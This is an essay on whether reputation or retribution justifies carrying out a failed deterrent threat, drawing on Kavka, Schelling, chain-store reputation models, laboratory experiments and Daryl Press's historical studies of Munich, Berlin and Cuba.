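# Reputation and retribution as reasons to carry out a deterrent threat that has failed

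## What is left to gain once a deterrent threat has failed?

A deterrent threat is a declared intention to harm another party if that party takes a specified action. Its purpose is to prevent the action, so a threat that works never has to be carried out. Governments use such threats against invasion and nuclear attack, courts use them against crime, and unions and employers use them against each other. If the other party acts anyway, the threat has failed, and whoever made it must decide whether to inflict the threatened harm even though it can no longer prevent the action.

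People who favour carrying out a failed threat usually appeal to reputation or to retribution. The argument from reputation is that future opponents will notice what happened and draw conclusions from it. Retribution is punishment that the wrongdoer deserves, whatever its later effects. In practice, people mix these two reasons with several others, mostly military, that would apply equally if nobody had made a threat.

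### Nation N

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a superpower, nation N, which believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will keep its rival from attacking or blackmailing it. Because a leak or a spy might expose a bluff, N sincerely intends to retaliate. But it also knows that if the attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's economic recovery, and perhaps put enough fallout and ash into the air to destroy the human race.

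Kavka first asks whether a nation, N, may form the intention to retaliate when an attack is only a possibility. A later chapter considers a nation that has suffered the surprise attack, has virtually nothing left to defend, and must choose whether to retaliate. Suppose N is now in that position, its intention was sincere, and its missiles still work. What would it achieve by launching them?

Carrying out the threat would not achieve what the intention was for. Unlike an intention to catch a train, which matters because of the act it leads to, a deterrent intention matters because of what other people do when they come to believe in it. If it succeeds, the intended act never takes place. Kavka uses the term "autonomous effects" for effects of having an intention that do not depend on acting on it. In his example, you will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight,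 you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very sick for a day. By the afternoon the money is in the bank, and drinking the toxin would earn nothing more. N, whose threat has failed, is worse off than the person who received the million, since it formed its intention and never got the reward. The benefit that led N to adopt the intention is, in Kavka's phrase, "now unobtainable".

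The philosopher Anthony Kenny makes the same point from the attacker's side in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). A deterrent is meant to influence a potential adversary's reasoning while he is still deciding whether to attack. If he attacks anyway, the deterrent has failed at the only time it could have worked, and retaliating cannot change that. Kenny was asking whether a government could consistently keep nuclear weapons while resolved never to fire them. He thought it could, but that if it announced this resolve, its weapons might no longer deter anyone. His argument therefore rules out preventing the attack N has just suffered as a reason for N to retaliate, but leaves other reasons open.

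The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1950s did much to found the modern theory of deterrence, thought this was true of threats in general, not just nuclear ones. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he observed that a person who threatens an act of mutual harm has no incentive to perform it either before the event or after, because only the threat serves the person's purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling accordingly defines a threat as a statement that one will do what one would "manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. He prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would want to act anyway. For example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat.

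Everyday usage and most governments don't distinguish threats that the threatener would want to carry out anyway from those it would not, but the distinction helps show which cases need explaining. A country that promises to fight if invaded is largely reporting what it would want to do in any case, so we can explain why it fights back without appealing to reputation or desert. The hard cases are those in which responding would harm the threatener and, judging only by what it could gain in this dispute, it would rather let the matter drop.

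### Credibility, resolve and reputation

To explain why anyone might believe a threat that its maker would prefer not to carry out, political scientists use several terms that ordinary speech tends to confuse. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines deterrence as the use of threats, often unspoken, to preserve the status quo, and compellence as their use to change it. Credibility is how likely others think it is that the threatener will carry out the threat. Resolve is a party's willingness to bear costs and risk war to get what it wants. A government can have resolve without credibility if nobody believes its threats because it lacks the weapons to carry them out. A timid government may still be quite believable when it would lose almost nothing by carrying out the punishment.

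An actor's reputation is what others believe about its lasting traits or habits, based on its past conduct. The kind that matters most in disputes over threats is a reputation for resolve. Among the many other kinds, Dafoe and colleagues mention reputations for keeping one's word, for ruthless retaliation, for greed and for sensitivity to insults. They advise writers to specify the trait and who holds the belief. This matters after a failed threat because one act of punishment can shape several beliefs at once. A government that strikes back to look steadfast may convince some of its neighbours only that it is dangerous.

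A threatener cannot directly control how carrying out a failed threat affects its reputation. Maeda (2024), in *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, stresses that an actor's reputation belongs to the people who hold it, not to the actor. Their belief may be out of date or wrong. An adversary can also judge a threat's credibility by the threatener's present forces and declared policy. Talk of "defending" a reputation is therefore a little misleading, because the threatener can only act and hope that others draw the inference it wants.

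The case for punishing after a failed threat is that it discourages later challenges. In Maeda's example of three states, if X responds to a provocation by Y with force, both Y and Z, an uninvolved observer, will be less inclined to challenge X in future. A weak response invites more challenges from both. In Schelling's version, a threatener makes its threat believable by pointing to the credibility that fulfilling it would give its later threats. For example, a private citizen who threatens to sue after a car accident is not very convincing, because a lawsuit is a nuisance and the citizen may never need to threaten one again. An insurance company is more convincing because the other side knows the company has future accidents to consider.

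That example depends entirely on the company's future accidents, and nothing in N's situation corresponds to them. Kavka warns that people apply to nuclear war a habit of thought suited to criminal punishment, where there is always another offender to deter. He stipulates that, in N's situation, any long-range deterrent benefit of retaliating is either absent or too small to outweigh the harm. A real nuclear war might not meet this condition, since other nuclear states would presumably survive to see how it ended. But deterring those states would mostly protect other countries, and a defender of retaliation would have to explain why N should kill millions of people for that benefit.

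### Lindberg's three reasons for striking back

The American writer Tod Lindberg gives a fuller list of motives in a chapter of Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004), a collection on the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. He begins by distinguishing a declared policy from a decision. Someone who has announced "if A, then B" must still decide what to do when A occurs. In January 1991, before the first Gulf War, the United States warned Iraq of the gravest consequences, which Lindberg takes to include nuclear retaliation, if it used chemical or biological weapons or set fire to oil wells. Iraq burned the wells, and no nuclear strike followed. Senior American officials later said they had been bluffing about the nuclear response to chemical and biological weapons.

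Lindberg thinks it entirely clear that if someone used a nuclear weapon against the United States, the country must counterattack those responsible and, if possible, destroy them. The aims would be to punish them, to incapacitate them so that they could not attack again, and to deter anyone else considering something similar. But he doubts that nuclear weapons serve these aims well. Punishment by nuclear strike would fall largely on civilians who had no say in the attack. Using a strike to incapacitate the attackers has the same defect, because only a tiny number of people would have taken part in the decision, and the strike would kill a great many who would never have joined in another attack.

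Lindberg argues that a counterstrike could not "restore" deterrence between the United States and its attacker, because the attacker was not deterred in the first place. Retaliation might still impress parties who had held back out of fear. Lindberg replies that those parties would stay afraid without a nuclear response, provided they expected a conventional war that overthrew their government and hunted them to the death. This reply depends heavily on American military power, and Lindberg himself says that his conclusions concern the United States at the time of writing, when its conventional superiority was overwhelming. A weaker state with no other way of reaching the attacker would face a real choice between carrying out the threat and doing very little.

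Two of Lindberg's reasons match the two we began with, but incapacitation matches neither. His "punishment" is retribution, at least if it is justified by what the attackers deserve, and his renewed deterrence works through reputation.

### Disabling, defending and bargaining

A state incapacitates an attacker when it destroys the attacker's means of attacking again. This is justified by the missiles or troops the attacker still has, and would be just as justified if the victim had never threatened anyone. Kavka grants, in favour of retaliation by N, that it would punish the leaders who committed the crime and stop them from dominating the postwar world. Only the punishment is retribution. Stopping the leaders is incapacitation, and N could have the same reason to do it if the attacker were a power it had never threatened.

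Defence is the protection of whatever the attack has not yet destroyed or taken. It is implicit in many discussions of failed threats, including Kenny's. Kenny argues that the crucial question for supporters of nuclear deterrence is "What do you do if the deterrent fails?" He presents it as a choice between carrying out the threat and giving up the good things the deterrent was meant to protect. Anyone who answers "carry it out" may be thinking of those good things, such as cities still standing or land the enemy has not occupied. That answer would then rest on a claim about what force can still save. Kenny disputes this claim, denying that a country that had undergone a nuclear attack would serve even its own interest by launching a retaliatory strike.

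A state may also hit back to end the war on better terms. It destroys a target and lets the enemy understand that more will follow unless the fighting stops. This is compellence, and it is easy to mistake for concern with reputation, since in both cases the state wants to look resolute. But a state that uses compellence is trying to change the enemy's next move in the present war, rather than to influence later disputes with this enemy or with others. The two motives are harder to tell apart in a long rivalry, where each clash runs into the next. Schelling notes that when the same two parties expect to bargain again, the opponent is also the audience for one's reputation.

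Suppose a government has announced that it will answer any armed raid across its border with an air strike. Soldiers from the neighbouring state cross one night, kill two guards and burn a customs post. The next week the government bombs an army depot across the border that it knows to be empty. The raid is over, so the strike defends nobody. The neighbour loses only a building and can still do everything it could do before. No war is under way, so the strike can't improve the terms on which one ends. If the strike is justified, it is because somebody will learn from it or because somebody deserved it.

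Small changes to the story remove one reason and leave the other. If the government burns down the depot and everyone, including the neighbour, blames an electrical fault, nobody learns anything about the government's resolve, and only desert could justify the act. If the raiders were bandits whom the neighbour had honestly tried to stop, the strike might still frighten other states into policing their borders harder, but it would punish a state that had done no wrong. And if there are no more raiders anywhere and no other state will ever have reason to test the government, there is no future challenge for even a widely known strike to prevent.

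Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, hold that an agent should carry out a failed threat simply because making the threat was rational. This argument is separate from those based on reputation and retribution.

Reputation is a reason to carry out a failed threat only if someone who may later consider a challenge learns of the punishment, connects it with the earlier threat, and expects the threatener to act the same way next time. Dafoe and colleagues observe that many kinds of reputation depend critically on how public an act is. Schelling similarly notes that negotiators can stake their reputation on a position only if outsiders learn both the opening demand and the final outcome. The expected gain must also outweigh what the threatener loses by punishing. Whether it does depends on how many challenges are still to come and how the challengers reason.

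Retribution doesn't require an audience, but it does require a guilty party, someone who did wrong by attacking and is answerable for it, and a punishment that reaches that party. Even in the original story, the bombed depot is a doubtful case, because the officer who ordered the raid may have lost nothing from the bombing. The problem is far worse for N, because its missiles might miss the few leaders who chose the war and would certainly kill millions of people who did not choose it.

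## When does punishing one challenger deter the next?

The argument from reputation assumes that a later challenger will care what happened to an earlier one. The United States relied heavily on this assumption during the Cold War because it had promised to defend many places that it did not value equally. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that American threats were interdependent. The country had to react in one place so that Soviet leaders would believe it would react in another. By "face" he meant chiefly this Soviet belief, and he thought it worth fighting for because American deterrence depended on it. He cared much less whether Europeans, Latin Americans or Asians thought the United States cowardly.

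Schelling's extreme case is California. If the United States let the Soviet Union have it, nobody could persuade the Soviet leaders that they couldn't also have Oregon, Florida or Maine. If they then reached for Texas and American forces attacked in full strength, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because by giving up California the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas. Schelling thinks deterrence abroad often depends on giving a distant place some of California's status. A government can't do this for every place it wants its rival to leave alone. A solemn congressional resolution about each one would "cheapen the currency", and neither side fully controls what the other expects.

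It is less clear, even from Schelling's own examples, how far the damage from one concession spreads. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, some people expected the Western powers to resist, and their failure to do so harmed them somewhat. Yet a few years later Schelling still considered West Berlin one of the most impregnable outposts of modern times, because the Western garrison had no graceful way to retreat. Giving way over the wall had evidently not convinced the Soviets that they could take the western half of the city. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) object that the strong version of the theory, in which conduct towards one country in Asia affects what a different country does in Europe, has been assumed more than argued for. Economists had the same problem when they tried to explain price wars.

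### Selten's chain store

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with one branch in each of 20 towns. As Trockel (1986) retells it in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, each town has one local shopkeeper who might open a competing shop. The shopkeepers decide one after another, each knowing everything that has happened so far. If a shopkeeper stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the shopkeeper earns 1 by using the money elsewhere. If the shopkeeper opens a shop, the chain can either share the market, which earns each of them 2, or start a price war, which earns each of them nothing.

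The chain is like a state that makes deterrent threats. Opening a shop is the forbidden action and a price war is the punishment. Once a shop has opened, the chain gets 0 from a price war and 2 otherwise, so it would prefer not to carry out its threat.

Selten argued that the chain would never fight, although common sense suggests that it should fight the first few shopkeepers to frighten off the rest. His argument uses backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. In the 20th town, the chain has no later shopkeepers to deter, so it will share the market, and the last shopkeeper, knowing this, will open. In the 19th town, the chain would fight only if doing so could keep the last shopkeeper out. But the last shopkeeper will open whatever happens, so the chain shares the 19th market too, and the 19th shopkeeper opens. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town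 and so on back to the first. Every shopkeeper opens, and the chain earns 2 in each town, or 40 in all.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that the conclusion is strange, because even if the chain had fought every shopkeeper so far, the next one would still have to expect it not to fight. Trockel asks what the eighth shopkeeper should do after watching the chain fight the first seven. He could follow the proof and open, or conclude from what he has seen that the chain would fight him too and stay out. If he and the next eight stay out, the chain earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those towns alone, which is already more than 40. Fighting would then have been profitable, and the eighth shopkeeper would have been right to take it seriously. Selten called the result a paradox because he found deterrence the more plausible outcome.

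The induction works only if there is a last challenger whom everyone can identify in advance. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the challengers never run out, it is easy to find an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own) where the defender would fight every challenger and so meets none. They also show that there are many other equilibria, so an endless series of challengers makes deterrence possible but not certain.

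The induction also requires common knowledge. All the shopkeepers must know that the chain prefers sharing to fighting, know that the others know it, and so on without end. This is a very strong assumption in disputes between states, because a government's opponents usually have some doubt about how much it wants to avoid war.

### A small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's finite series of challengers but added a small chance that the defender likes to fight. They call the two types of defender weak and strong, but "ordinary" and "tough" are better names here because the types differ in what they want rather than in power. Only the defender knows which type it is. The payoffs in each round are as follows, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1.

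| What happens | Challenger | Ordinary defender | Tough defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Challenge, and the defender gives way | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Challenge, and the defender punishes | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

A challenger gains *b* if nobody punishes it and loses 1 − *b* if somebody does. The gain equals the loss when *b* is 0.5 and is nine times the loss when *b* is 0.9. The challenger breaks even when the chance of punishment equals *b*.

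Let *p* be the probability that challengers assign to the defender being tough. The last challenger knows that an ordinary defender will give way and only a tough one will fight, so it stays out if *p* is greater than *b*.

With two challengers left, an ordinary defender may punish the first to pass for a tough defender. Suppose *p* is below *b*, so the last challenger will challenge unless *p* rises. If ordinary defenders always punished, the last challenger would learn nothing from a punishment and would still challenge. If they never punished, a single punishment would prove toughness, so every ordinary defender would want to bluff. In equilibrium, an ordinary defender therefore bluffs just often enough that seeing a punishment raises *p* to exactly *b*, which leaves the last challenger indifferent between challenging and staying out.

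Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of punishment. A tough defender always punishes, so the belief after a punishment equals *p* divided by the overall probability of punishment. For that belief to be *b*, the overall probability must be *p*/*b*. The second-to-last challenger therefore stays out if *p*/*b* is greater than *b*, that is, if *p* is greater than *b*². The same steps give a threshold of *b*³ with three challengers left and *bⁿ* with *n* left.

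This threshold shrinks very fast when *b* is moderate and much more slowly when challengers have a lot to gain.

| Challengers left | Belief in toughness that deters, *b* = 0.5 | Belief in toughness that deters, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

If *b* is 0.5 and ten challengers are left, the threshold is 1/1024, or about 0.1%. A challenger who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender enjoys fighting will therefore stay out. If *b* is 0.9, that chance is enough to deter the challenger only if at least 66 challengers are left.

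Suppose a challenger comes anyway, perhaps by mistake, while many others are waiting. The threat has failed, and an ordinary defender must decide whether to carry it out. It loses 1 by punishing. If it gives way, every later challenger will know it is ordinary and come, and it will earn nothing for the rest of the game. So it punishes, and is right to do so, even though it dislikes fighting, as Selten's chain did. Challengers who foresee this stay out, so the defender rarely has to punish anyone.

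Milgrom and Roberts reach the same result with challengers who suspect instead that the defender follows a fixed habit, either always fighting or always sharing. As this suspicion approaches zero, so does the chance that anyone sees a fight, but deterrence remains. Kreps and Wilson, crediting Milgrom, add that deterrence can survive even if every challenger knows the defender is ordinary, provided that each is unsure whether the others know. This work partly supplies the mechanism that Schelling's argument lacked. On this account, Berlin is connected to Formosa because the Soviet leaders can learn from either one how much the United States minds a fight.

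### Why the reason fades near the end

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which *b* is 0.5 and challengers begin with a 10% suspicion that the defender is tough. Of 20 challengers, the first 17 stay out. When three are left, the suspicion needed to deter a challenger rises to 12.5%, so the 18th comes. An ordinary defender now punishes only one time in three. If it does, the suspicion rises to 25% and the 19th challenger may or may not come. If it gives way, the last two challengers come and meet no resistance. An ordinary defender never punishes the 20th challenger, regardless of how it treated earlier ones.

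Even so, an ordinary defender that values a quiet round at 2 can expect 34 over the whole game, all of it from the 17 quiet rounds at the beginning. It could expect nothing if everyone had known its preferences from the start. A reputation is useful only for deterring future challenges, so the defender has less reason to maintain it as fewer rounds remain.

Impatience has the same effect as a short future. Kreps and Wilson calculate that an ordinary defender gives way at the first challenge if it values the next round at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the present one, which is a third if *a* is 2. A leader who expects to leave office next spring might value the next round less than that, even if the country will face challenges for decades.

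Some of the model's assumptions favour punishment. Kreps and Wilson assume that after a single concession no challenger will ever again think the defender tough, whatever it does. A smaller loss of reputation would also support their equilibrium, provided it did the defender more harm than the fight would. In another equilibrium, challengers take punishment as evidence of weakness. Bayes' rule allows this because no defender is expected to punish in that equilibrium, and the rule doesn't restrict beliefs after events with zero probability. Kreps and Wilson reject it as not very sensible, since a tough defender seems at least as likely as an ordinary one to break the pattern by fighting. That is reasonable for shops, but observers of an unexpected attack by a state might have other explanations for it, such as panic or trouble at home.

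The defender is worse off if it is as unsure about the challenger as the challenger is about it. Kreps and Wilson consider a single challenger who returns repeatedly and may also prefer fighting to staying out. Each side now has a reputation to protect and would lose it by backing down, as in the game of chicken. In each round, each side is likely to fight again and has only a small chance of giving in. Both may start the contest almost certain that it will leave them worse off in the short run. The Soviet Union and the United States were much closer to this situation than to that of a chain store facing 20 shopkeepers who each make a single decision. For such rivals, the losses from carrying out one threat may be the first of many.

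Challengers in these models also see exactly what the defender did. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), the economists Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that a long-lived player whose opponents see only noisy signs of its conduct cannot keep up for ever a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if they knew its true preferences. Once opponents are nearly certain that a defender is tough, they will put an apparent lapse down to noise, which tempts an ordinary defender to avoid a fight now and then. The lapses accumulate, and opponents eventually work out that the defender is ordinary. This may take a very long time, and a patient defender can benefit from the false impression until then. But a government that relies on covert or deniable reprisals should not expect one of them to settle its reputation permanently.

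### What people do in the laboratory

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the same reasoning on volunteers, using loans instead of fights. In each round of an eight-round sequence, one player decided whether to lend, and the borrower then decided whether to repay. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but a few, in a proportion the experimenters controlled, earned more by repaying. After many sequences, the players behaved roughly as the theory implies. Borrowers who would have gained by defaulting repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more often towards the end.

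However, borrowers kept repaying for longer than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders came to the laboratory with a "homemade" belief that there was an extra 17% chance a borrower would prefer to repay. That is plausible, since people do meet honest borrowers, but Camerer and Weigelt inferred the figure from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

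Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, used the chain-store game with eight challengers. Ordinary defenders often fought the early challengers, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no tough defenders to imitate. Reputation requires some doubt about whether a defender is tough, and the players seem to have supplied that doubt themselves. The general idea of investing in a reputation therefore held up well, but several of the specific predictions that Jung and colleagues drew from Kreps and Wilson's model did not.

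The theory's most useful prediction for someone facing a failed threat is that punishment makes more sense when more challengers are waiting. Tingley and Walter (2011) tested this in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* by having some defenders face four challengers and others eight. They told challengers that a third of defenders were tough. With eight challengers, the theory predicted that ordinary defenders would fight any of the first three who entered, and that those three would stay out. With four, it predicted that ordinary defenders would fight only some of the time from the start, and that about 36% of challengers would enter in each round until a defender gave way.

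Players played the two games in almost the same way. In both, most of the first challengers went ahead, and most ordinary defenders gave way to them. In the first round, defenders facing eight challengers fought 24 percentage points less often than those facing four, when they should have fought more often. In later rounds, both groups fought too often, and many still punished challengers in the second-to-last round. Practice helped a little, as more defenders fought early by the fourth repetition, but about half of those facing eight challengers still gave way to the first.

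The comments players wrote afterwards suggest why. Some chose whichever option paid more in the current round. Others had adopted "always fight" as a motto and kept to it after it had stopped being useful. A few may have disliked looking weak, but a general taste for fighting can't explain much, because ordinary defenders punished only 8% of the time in a version with one round.

Reputations did deter challengers. Those who had seen a defender give way were significantly more likely to challenge than those who had not, and from about the third round, defenders who had never given way kept many challengers out. However, Tingley and Walter asked defenders to choose their response before learning whether anyone had challenged them. The defenders were therefore committing themselves in advance, which may be easier than deciding to fight once deterrence has failed. A one-round follow-up found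 virtually no difference between this method and ordinary turn-taking, but defenders have no reputation to protect in a single round. Tingley and Walter also caution that students in a laboratory may not behave like heads of state.

### A rule of thumb

A government whose threat has failed won't know *b* or its rivals' estimate of *p*. But it can make a rougher calculation that keeps the main lesson of these models. Let C be the cost of punishing, N the number of later occasions on which someone might challenge, and q the chance that the potential challenger on each occasion will have learned of the punishment. Let d be the amount by which learning of it lowers that party's chance of challenging, and L the loss from each challenge.

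On each later occasion, there is a chance q that the punishment has any influence at all. If it has, it makes a challenge less likely by d, and each challenge that doesn't come saves L. The expected saving is q × d × L for one occasion and N times as much for all of them. As far as reputation goes, then, punishing pays if

C < N × q × d × L.

C should include the punished party's likely retaliation. d should be measured against what the later party would do if the threatener had let the first challenge pass, since some parties would not have mounted a challenge in either case. Occasions far in the future should count for less, and so should those that differ greatly from the present dispute, because, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note, a reputation is useful only where the features of the first incident are likely to hold in the next. A government's air strike over a border raid may be weak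 evidence of how it would respond to a tariff.

The rule fits Tingley and Walter's laboratory game well enough to show what the players got wrong. An ordinary defender earned 300 points if nobody challenged, 160 if it gave way and 70 if it fought. Fighting therefore earned 90 points less than giving way, and a defender who gave way to a later challenge earned 140 less than if nobody had challenged. Every challenger saw the record, so q was 1. With seven challengers still to come, fighting was worthwhile if it lowered each one's chance of challenging by a little over 9 percentage points. With only one to come, it had to lower that chance by 64 percentage points. Defenders who gave way at the start and those who fought to the second-to-last round had both misjudged the value of N.

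Suppose again that a government has promised an air strike in response to any armed raid across its border. A strike would cost it $8 million in total, each raid costs it $10 million, and hearing of a strike lowers a potential raider's chance of attacking by 20 percentage points. The border is violent, with 12 more occasions for a raid in the next few years, and nine out of ten potential raiders would hear of the strike. The expected saving is 12 × 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $21.6 million, which is more than the strike would cost, so the government should carry out its threat.

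The same government, with the same resolve, might face the same offence on a quiet border where it expects only two more such occasions. On each, there is an even chance that the party concerned would have heard of the strike. The saving then falls to 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million, and the government should let the raid go.

The answer on the violent border depends heavily on d. If hearing of a strike lowered the chance of a raid by only 5 percentage points, the saving would be $5.4 million and the strike would no longer be worth its cost. Political scientists disagree about d more than about anything else in the formula. Some find that leaders pay little attention to whether an opponent carried out its earlier threats, while others find that states that back down face more challenges. N also varies widely, from one or two in an isolated quarrel to perhaps many thousands among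 AI agents that constantly trade with each other.

### Limited strikes and all-out nuclear war

Suppose a rival fires a few missiles at an air base after the victim promised to reply in kind. Both states survive, their rivalry continues, and every other government knows what happened. N may well be 10 and q close to 1, which favors the argument from reputation.

C is hard to estimate because a limited reprisal may escalate. Schelling wrote that the American commitment to Berlin threatened to start a process that might quickly get out of hand. Suppose the reprisal itself would cost $5 billion, each later attack would cost $10 billion, and d is 0.2. The expected saving is $20 billion. If the reprisal also carries a 1% risk of a war costing $1,000 billion, C is $15 billion, which is less than the expected saving. At a 2% risk, C rises to $25 billion and the reprisal is no longer worthwhile.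 No government can reliably tell a 1% risk of war from a 2% risk, so even with a large N the case for a limited strike may rest on a guess.

After an all-out nuclear attack, N and L both fall sharply. A country that has lost its cities, and perhaps its government, has few future disputes in which a reputation could help it and little left for a challenger to take. If it counts only its own losses, C may be small too, since the enemy has already done most of what it can. Both sides of the formula are then close to zero, and reputation gives the country hardly any reason to act.

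Deterring later attacks is unlikely to justify nuclear retaliation if a nation also counts the people its missiles would kill. Suppose that retaliation would kill 50 million people and that other nuclear states would survive to learn from it. Suppose also that there are five later occasions for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, that everyone knows about the retaliation, and that it lowers the chance of attack on each occasion by 10 percentage points. The retaliation would save more lives than it took only if each later attack would kill more than 100 million people. Kavka stipulated that nation N had no long-range deterrent benefit large enough to justify retaliating, and on these figures that looks realistic for most all-out wars.

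An all-out attack can still be deterred. In Kreps and Wilson's terms it is a last round, so the attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is greater than *b*, which may be tiny. If the attacker would lose 99 times what it hoped to gain, *b* is 0.01, and any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough. But that chance can't come from the victim's concern for its reputation, since an ordinary defender always gives way in the last round. The attacker must fear something else, such as a wish for revenge, a submarine commander acting alone, or a government that would retaliate because it thought the attacker deserved it.

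## Do leaders judge a threat by whether earlier threats were kept?

A government that punishes for the sake of its reputation expects future challengers to care about its record. In the rule of thumb, d is the drop in a party's chance of challenging once it learns of the punishment. From the 1990s to the mid-2000s, several political scientists studied past crises for leaders who judged threats by the threatener's record, and found few. If these sceptics are right, d is close to zero, and a threatener has little reputational reason to punish the first challenger, even when many others might follow.

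### Two theories of credibility

The political scientist Daryl Press is probably the best-known sceptic. Press's book *Calculating Credibility* (2005) compares two accounts of how leaders decide whether to believe a threat. According to past actions theory, they consider whether the threatener kept its earlier threats and promises. According to current calculus theory, which Press defends, they consider whether it has the power to carry out the present threat and enough interest in the matter to do so.

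The older view took all of these into account. *Credible To Whom?* (Casler 2021) gives the usual formula of deterrence theory as capabilities times interests times reputation for resolve. Multiplying them is sensible because reputation adds nothing to a threat if the threatener has no means of carrying it out or no reason to, though nobody can measure the three on a common scale. Press in effect removes reputation from the formula.

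Past actions theory and current calculus theory both predict that others will believe a threat from a strong state with a record of fighting, so the two are hard to tell apart in such cases. Their predictions differ for a state that has power and a reason to act but has repeatedly backed down. If past actions theory is right, the state's credibility should fall with each retreat, and its opponents should mention the retreats when they discuss among themselves what it will do next. If current calculus theory is right, the state's credibility should hold steady, or rise if its forces are growing, and its opponents should mostly discuss troops, missiles and what is at stake.

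These predictions concern what leaders say in private. A HuffPost commentary on the debate noted that Press relied on official transcripts and declassified memos and avoided public statements made to persuade. A minister who tells parliament that the enemy is bluffing may only want to calm people down, but has good reason to want an accurate answer when asking the general staff whether the enemy will fight.

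### Germany, 1938–39

The Munich agreement of September 1938 is the standard example of a concession that ruined a reputation. Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, the fortified border region of Czechoslovakia. In August 1939, shortly before invading Poland, Hitler told his generals why they need not fear the two countries' threats: "Our enemies are worms. I saw them at Munich." Advocates of firmness have quoted this remark ever since.

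Press's article *The Credibility of Power* (2004) argues instead that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. The summer of 1938 is the best test of this. By then the Allies had tolerated German rearmament, the march into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and the annexation of Austria, so anyone judging them by their record should have expected them to give way over Czechoslovakia too.

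Many German generals expected a war instead, and thought Germany would lose it. Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's general staff, argued this in a series of memoranda and resigned in August 1938. After a speech by Hitler that month, a few generals tried to point out the defects in Germany's preparations to him. One warned that the fortifications in the west could hold out for only three weeks, and Hitler lost his temper.

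A year later Germany had a larger army, stronger western defences and the equipment of the defeated Czechs, and it was about to sign a pact with the Soviet Union. According to surviving notes, Hitler said a good deal about these matters in his speech to the generals in August 1939. He told them that Britain had hardly begun to rearm and could send only a few divisions, that supplies from the east would defeat a blockade, and that the French could not successfully attack from the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts. He made the remark about worms in the middle of this military argument. Hitler was wrong about what the Allies would do, since Britain and France both declared war within two weeks. Press's evidence concerns how leaders judge threats, and leaders who use the method he describes can still judge wrongly.

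The evidence from 1939 is weaker than that from 1938. Munich damaged the Allies' record, but it also gave Germany the Czech border fortifications, and the following March Germany took most of the rest of Czechoslovakia, including its arms factories. Germany should therefore have feared Allied threats less in 1939 whether it judged them by that record or by the military balance. Hitler also mentioned Munich. Press can reasonably argue that the military balance mattered more to him, but it is hard to show that Munich didn't matter at all.

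### Berlin and Cuba

Press's stronger case comes from the Cold War, when the two theories predicted opposite trends. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. If they refused, he would give East Germany control of their access routes to the city, which it could then close. George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, call this the Berlin deadline crisis. Khrushchev let the deadline pass without acting. He made similar threats over the next three years, set a new deadline in 1961, and dropped that too.

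Press's doctoral thesis, *What Causes Credibility?* (2001), uses American and British archives to trace what officials in both countries believed about Soviet threats. They took these threats more seriously in 1962 than in 1958. If broken threats damage credibility, Khrushchev's missed deadlines should have had the opposite effect. When officials tried to predict what he would do, they seldom mentioned those deadlines and instead asked whether he could carry out the present threat and whether it would serve his interests.

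Khrushchev's failure to act in May 1959 did not reduce his missile force or his stake in East Germany. Soviet nuclear forces were growing, so the United States could be less and less confident of surviving a war over Berlin. Khrushchev also had an obvious motive to act, because thousands of East Germans were leaving through the city every month until the Wall went up in August 1961.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came a year after the last Berlin deadline and involved many of the same American officials, who had watched Khrushchev back down for four years. Yet senior leaders were convinced that if they used force against Cuba, he would immediately attack Berlin. President Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets an excuse to take the city. According to past actions theory, Kennedy should have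 been inclined to discount the threat to Berlin, but it was a major reason for his caution.

Leaders can doubt a nuclear threat and still be deterred by it. Suppose Khrushchev's retreats had cut the perceived chance that he would act from 30% to 15%, and that the Americans would have refrained from attacking Cuba at any chance above 1%. His record would then have halved his credibility without changing what anyone did. This may well explain some of the caution in Washington, but it doesn't explain Press's finding that officials became more worried over time.

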